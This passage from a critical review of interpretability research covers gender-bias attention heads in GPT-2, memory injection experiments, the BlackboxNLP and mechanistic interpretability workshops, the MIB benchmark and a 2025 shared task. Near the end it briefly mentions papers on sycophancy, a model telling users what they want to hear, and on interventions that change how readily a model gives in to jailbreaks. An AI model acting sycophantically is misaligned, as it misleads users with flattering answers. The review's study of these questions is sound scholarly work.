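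Causal mediation analysis, which an earlier group had already applied to gender bias, tests one head at a time. It measures how much the swap raises the probability of the unstereotypical pronoun relative to the stereotypical one, and the researchers kept the ten heads with the largest effect. Testing heads individually can miss those that work in combination, but testing every combination is infeasible because there are more than 700 trillion ways to choose ten heads from 144.

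Automated circuit discovery tests the connections between components instead. It removes each connection that makes little difference to the pronoun prediction, and what remains is a circuit. DiffMask+, the researchers' own method, searches for a good set of heads all at once. It gives head $i$ a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1 and blends the head's normal output $h_i$ with its output $\tilde h_i$ on the paired sentence:

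$$h_i' = (1 - m_i)\,h_i + m_i\,\tilde h_i$$

Training then adjusts all 144 numbers together so that the pronoun flips, only about ten heads change, and the model's other predictions stay roughly the same.

All three methods shared five of their top ten heads, and most of the heads were in the last four layers. The earlier group had used different sentences and found heads in the middle layers, so where the heads appear depends partly on the test data. Chintam and colleagues say that circuit discovery needs the most computation and that DiffMask+ is very efficient, but they give no running times or other figures.

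To see whether the heads were useful for reducing bias, they fine-tuned different parts of the model on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. In the table, perplexity measures how badly the model predicts Wikipedia text, so lower is better. BLiMP tests grammar, and higher is better. The last three columns give the share of cases in which the model prefers the stereotype, where 0.50 means no preference.

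| Part fine-tuned | Perplexity | BLiMP | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.69 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Whole model | 34.16 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Ten random heads | 27.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Last four attention layers | 26.67 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Causal mediation heads | 27.62 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| DiffMask+ heads | 27.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

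On CrowS-Pairs, a broad test of gender stereotypes, bias fell only when the heads that the methods had found were fine-tuned, and the reduction was modest. On WinoBias, which tests stereotypes about occupations, fine-tuning those heads helped less than fine-tuning the last four attention layers, and no more than fine-tuning random heads. The narrow interventions also raised perplexity by about 17%, so Chintam and colleagues understate the harm to general language ability when they call it minimal. Fine-tuning random heads raised perplexity about as much, so using the methods to choose heads did not reduce that harm.

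The heads found by circuit discovery have exactly the same scores in every column as those found by causal mediation, although the reported overlaps imply that the two sets were different. One row may be a copying error. The researchers stress that they studied one small English model and treated gender as binary. In 2025 other researchers released MIB, a benchmark that uses shared tasks to compare methods for locating components, which is a better basis for choosing between them than a single case study.

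### Supplying a missing fact

To complete "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of", a model must identify the reef as the Great Barrier Reef and then retrieve its location. In *Memory Injections*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023) suspected that models often store both facts but fail to retrieve the first. They tested two GPT-2 models, with 12 and 36 layers, on 106 handwritten questions and 1,000 questions generated from templates. Each two-step question had a one-step version that named the subject.

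They first looked at which words individual heads promote, by multiplying each head's output by the matrix that normally produces the model's final scores. In some cases a head promoted relevant words for the one-step question but not for its two-step partner. They then tried to supply the missing information. To inject "The Great Barrier Reef", they converted its tokens back into a vector $B^*$ using the transpose of the same matrix, and added it to the combined output of the attention heads in one layer:

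$$a' = \sum_j h_j + \tau B^*$$

Here $\tau$ is the strength of the injection. The researchers tried a range of strengths at every layer and recorded how much the probability of the correct next token changed. For the coral reef question, one injection raised the probability of "Australia" by 189%.

The abstract reports increases of "up to 424%". That is the average increase for the smaller model on the template questions, at the best layer and strength and with outliers excluded. The researchers chose the best settings using the same questions they report results on. The other best-case increases were 204% for the larger model on the template questions, and 45% and 68% for the two models on the handwritten ones.

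The percentage describes a relative change in probability, not in how many questions the model gets right. In the template questions, the smaller model initially gave the correct token an average probability of 0.00086. A 424% increase would raise that to about 0.0045, or less than half of one per cent, and the model would nearly always still favour another word. The model did no better on the one-step versions of these questions, where the average probability was 0.0007. It probably did not know most of these facts, so the dataset with the most impressive figure is a poor test of the idea that models know the facts but fail to retrieve them.

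The handwritten questions are a better test. On these, the smaller model gave the correct token an average probability of 0.157 in the one-step version and 0.087 in the two-step version, which suggests a failure of retrieval. Some individual gains were also large. Injecting "Mount Everest" raised the probability of "Himalayan" as the range containing the world's highest peak from 3.4% to 22.6%.

Injecting common random words usually lowered the probability of the right answer, and any increase was much smaller than the one from the relevant phrase, so the content of the injection matters. But this control does not rule out the simpler explanation that "Great Barrier Reef" makes "Australia" more likely regardless of the question. Injecting the phrase into unrelated questions would have tested that. The method also needs someone to supply the missing fact, and that person could just as well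 put it in the prompt. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) restates the method with the same coral reef example, so it adds no independent evidence.

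## What happened at the workshop and around it, 2024 to 2026

In November 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe presented "Mechanistic?" at the seventh BlackboxNLP, in Miami. They described two cultural senses of the word "mechanistic" in addition to its two technical senses. In the narrow cultural sense, research is mechanistic if it comes from the mechanistic interpretability community, whatever its methods. The broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research in AI.

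### A label for people

The narrow cultural sense explains some otherwise puzzling classifications. In his guide, Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic interpretability but not ROME, a method for rewriting facts in a model, although ROME relies on activation patching. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he avoided a strict technical definition and said the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. Jacob Andreas, who had joked about reinventing probing, guessed in 2024 that the distinction depended mainly on "the authors' social network".

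Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the broad cultural sense of the term to incentives: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, had given millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability. Student societies at elite universities discussed it over meals. NLP researchers who adopted the label could share the attention.

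They thought the communities still differed in where they went and what they studied. The slides for the Miami talk state that mechanistic interpretability researchers "rarely attend" NLP conferences or BlackboxNLP, despite outreach. NLP researchers drew more on linguistics and the theory of formal languages, while the newcomers often followed Anthropic's lead. After Anthropic published promising results with sparse autoencoders in 2023, for example, a wave of papers followed. (A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a very large set.)

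The claim about venues was already too strong in 2024. Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Arthur Conmy published edge attribution patching, a method for finding circuits, in the same Miami proceedings. Conmy came from the newer community and had worked on one of its best-known circuit studies. That July, Belinkov, Michael Hanna and Sandro Pezzelle had presented an improved version of the method at the newer community's own workshop.

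Not everyone accepted the broad cultural sense of the term, either. In their preface to the proceedings, the organisers of BlackboxNLP 2025 listed mechanistic interpretability as one of fifteen topics, separate from probing and saliency. Wiegreffe herself co-wrote a 2025 paper that cites "Mechanistic?" for the view that causal analysis is what sets the field apart.

### Separate workshops

The newcomers' workshop met on 27 July 2024 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, by the organisers Barez, Chan and colleagues, described the subject as reverse-engineering trained networks to understand the algorithms they have learned. The organisers also included Nanda, the physicist Max Tegmark and Mor Geva, an established NLP researcher. David Bau, an invited speaker at BlackboxNLP in 2022, gave the first talk, and Chris Olah spoke remotely.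 NLP researchers therefore took part from the start, even though the venue was separate.

The second workshop, held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, drew over 600 people, according to Andrew Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. Lee had co-written the Othello paper presented in Singapore. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026) announced the third workshop for July in Seoul and invited work at any stage. The workshop does not publish proceedings, so researchers can present work there and still publish it elsewhere.

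The New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop, a regional series, also began in 2024. The topics for its third edition, in Boston, include probes and feature attribution (NEMI, 2026). Feature attribution includes saliency maps, from which Olah had wanted to distance his work. The term also returned to computer vision, where it originated, in 2025, when Rott Shaham, Gandelsman and colleagues organised the workshop *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* at CVPR, a leading conference in that field.

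### A common benchmark

By 2025 researchers had many methods for finding circuits but usually tested each on its own examples with its own measure. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), published at ICML, proposed a Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to make the methods comparable. Its 23 authors included four past or future BlackboxNLP organisers and Iván Arcuschin of the ICML workshop.

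The first track tests methods for finding circuits. One task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The others are arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. To test a circuit, the researchers replace every activation outside it with the activation from a second input that has a different right answer. They then measure $m$, how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the other one, and calculate the circuit's faithfulness:

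$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $N$ is the whole model, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. Suppose the whole model scores "Mary" 4 points above the other name, and the fully replaced model scores it 4 points below. A circuit that scores "Mary" 2 points above the other name then has a faithfulness of (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 0.75.

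A larger circuit has an easier job, so the benchmark measures faithfulness at several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards. With $k$ as the share of connections included, it calculates two scores:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher when a method finds the parts that help the model answer correctly. CMD, the circuit-model distance, measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the whole model's, including the effect of parts that push the model towards a wrong answer, so its ideal value is zero. A CPR well above 1 means that the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the model does, so the same circuits cannot also have a low CMD.

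Exact patching reruns the model for each connection, which takes too long in large models. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which describe how the output responds to very small changes. Replacing an activation entirely is not a small change, so the improved version averages the gradients over several steps between the two inputs. This version did best overall. Exact patching was less reliable, partly because it was so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. It also tests connections one at a time, and removing many together can have a different effect.

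The researchers also trained a model to contain a known circuit, so they could check the answers directly. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a connection in the true circuit above one outside it. The versions of edge attribution patching scored between 0.71 and 0.81, random rankings scored 0.44, and exact patching scored 0.28. Attribution methods that rank whole components instead of connections scored 0.30 and 0.62.

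### Looking for a carried one

The second track tests whether and where a model represents a particular intermediate quantity. For example, adding 17 and 25 on paper requires carrying a one from the units to the tens, while adding 30 and 47 does not. If a set of features in the model represents the carry, then copying their values from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

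Researchers must first choose whether to swap the raw dimensions of an activation vector, the features of a sparse autoencoder, or directions learned by distributed alignment search (DAS), which is trained directly on the swapping test. DAS did best overall. When Mueller and colleagues looked for the chosen answer to multiple-choice questions in Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, DAS scored 95% on average across layers, raw dimensions 84% and sparse autoencoder features 73%. They concluded that the autoencoder features were no better than raw dimensions across the benchmark. The comparison favours DAS because it is trained on the quantity it is used to find, but raw dimensions have no such advantage over the autoencoder features.

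No method found the carry reliably. DAS reached 65% in the best layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and 35% in Gemma. The models may not add the way people do on paper. A 2025 workshop paper by Wenyu Du and colleagues builds on evidence that language models use a "bag of heuristics" for arithmetic, with individual neurons favouring particular number patterns.

### Suzhou, November 2025

The eighth BlackboxNLP met in Suzhou, China. The organisers received 99 submissions, about 50% more than in Singapore, and accepted 28 full papers and 26 extended abstracts. They also ran a shared task, an open competition in which teams tested their methods on MIB. The programme included a 45-minute panel, which the preface describes as a roundtable on the shared task, whereas the panel in Singapore had discussed why the two communities did not meet.

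*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) calls the competition "community-wide", but only four teams entered, with ten methods between them. Two of the teams shared eight of their nine members, so the entries came from only three research groups. A third team included Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, who were among the organisers.

Philipp Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores of several existing methods. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, the team with the two organisers, removed connections whose estimated effect switched between positive and negative from one sample of the data to another. They also set a fixed share of positive connections in each circuit and chose the connections with a more exact optimisation method. The table shows the results on the three settings required of every team in this track. "Names" is the task with Mary and John,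 and "choice" is multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. Qwen is a Chinese model with half a billion parameters.

| Method | CMD: GPT-2, names | CMD: Qwen, names | CMD: Qwen, choice | CPR: GPT-2, names | CPR: Qwen, names | CPR: Qwen, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
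| Attribution patching, improved | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Combined scores | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Stable connections | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |

Combining scores gave the best CPR in all three settings. CMD improved only slightly because the existing methods already scored close to zero on the sentences with names. The third team, which traced whole paths through the network instead of single connections, matched the best CMD on GPT-2 but scored 0.57 on Qwen. Arad and colleagues named no overall winner and did not compare running times.

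Only one team entered the second track. It added nonlinear functions to DAS and did better at locating facts about cities in Llama, with the average score for a city's country, for example, rising from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough nonlinear method can find features that the model doesn't contain. Critics had raised a similar objection to the nonlinear probe of the Othello board. In this case, the simpler of the team's two methods did about as well as the more flexible one, and on the carry it did no better than ordinary DAS.

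### How much of the work was mechanistic

The abstracts in the proceedings of BlackboxNLP (2025) can be counted by the same rule as those from Singapore. The table leaves out the four shared-task papers because the organisers set the subject of those papers.

| Archival papers | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 29 | 28 |
| Narrow sense | 4 (14%) | 7 (25%) |
| Broad sense | 14 (48%) | 17 (61%) |

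Both shares rose, but the numbers are small. If the underlying share of narrow papers had stayed the same, a gap at least this wide would still appear about one time in three. The classification also depends on judgement. Three more papers might count in the narrow sense, including one that trains a model's attention to focus on the right words, and another three might count in the broad sense. Adding the shared task papers, which all concern causal methods, would bring the totals to 11 of 32 in the narrow sense and 21 of 32 in the broad sense.

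The seven narrow papers cover more varied subjects than the four from Singapore. Some intervene on a model to stop it leaking email addresses, restore its accuracy on computer code, or change how readily it gives in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat its safety training. AI safety topics had also reached this NLP workshop's extended abstracts, three of which are about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

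The word "mechanistic" had spread less than the methods, even though Saphra and Wiegreffe had titled a section of their paper "We are all mechanistic now". Only three of the 28 Suzhou papers contain the word in their title or abstract, and only one of those three is among the seven with causal work.

None of the seven was among the three papers chosen for talks, whereas all the narrow papers in Singapore had been chosen. But one of the three talks presented Circuit-Tracer, a software library for finding circuits and intervening on them. Two of its four authors, Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, worked at Anthropic. Some of the newer community's leading researchers were therefore publishing at BlackboxNLP by 2025, though the shared task had attracted few outsiders.

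### From reverse engineering to practical use

In "Mechanistic?", Saphra and Wiegreffe warned that people worried about AI risk might turn away from mechanistic interpretability, and that the field could lose some of its funding as a result. Several of these people had already questioned its value in 2023.

In late 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, led by Nanda, argued for a "pragmatic" approach. Researchers would start from a concrete safety problem, use whatever knowledge of a model's internals helped, and judge the work by measurable results. Complete reverse engineering would no longer be the main goal. Other researchers defended that older goal, which people began to call "ambitious" interpretability. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the programme of the 2026 ICML workshop to encourage debate between the two sides.

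This is a smaller change than Saphra and Wiegreffe feared. The pragmatic researchers were still studying the insides of models, and the workshops kept growing, or at least kept being held. But attendance figures can't show how many people came because of AI risk, or whether funders had become less generous.

The pragmatic approach also brings the newcomers closer to a view NLP researchers already held, that interpretability should be useful in practice. In Singapore, Bosselut had complained that interpretability did little to help improve models. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) added a topic on turning interpretability findings into practical solutions. The pragmatic approach also loosens the technical meaning of "mechanistic", since a simple probe qualifies if it helps detect a problem.

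### Budapest and the return of an old problem

The organisers scheduled the ninth BlackboxNLP workshop for 28 October 2026 in Budapest, again alongside EMNLP (BlackboxNLP, 2026). They replaced the previous year's competition with a special track for papers of up to six pages that reproduce established interpretability results and test their robustness.

The reasons in the organisers' call are that popular methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, and that some striking results on BERT and GPT-2 may hold only for particular datasets or models. The organisers asked for random baselines, effect sizes and tests on new data. They also encouraged participants in the accompanying Reproducibility Challenge to try other languages and to remove parts of a method to see which ones matter (BlackboxNLP, 2026).

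Zhang and Bowman had raised the problem that random networks pose for probes at the first BlackboxNLP in 2018. Causal tests also need controls. For example, the memory injection study from the Singapore workshop lacked a test on unrelated questions. A six-page replication could fill this kind of gap.
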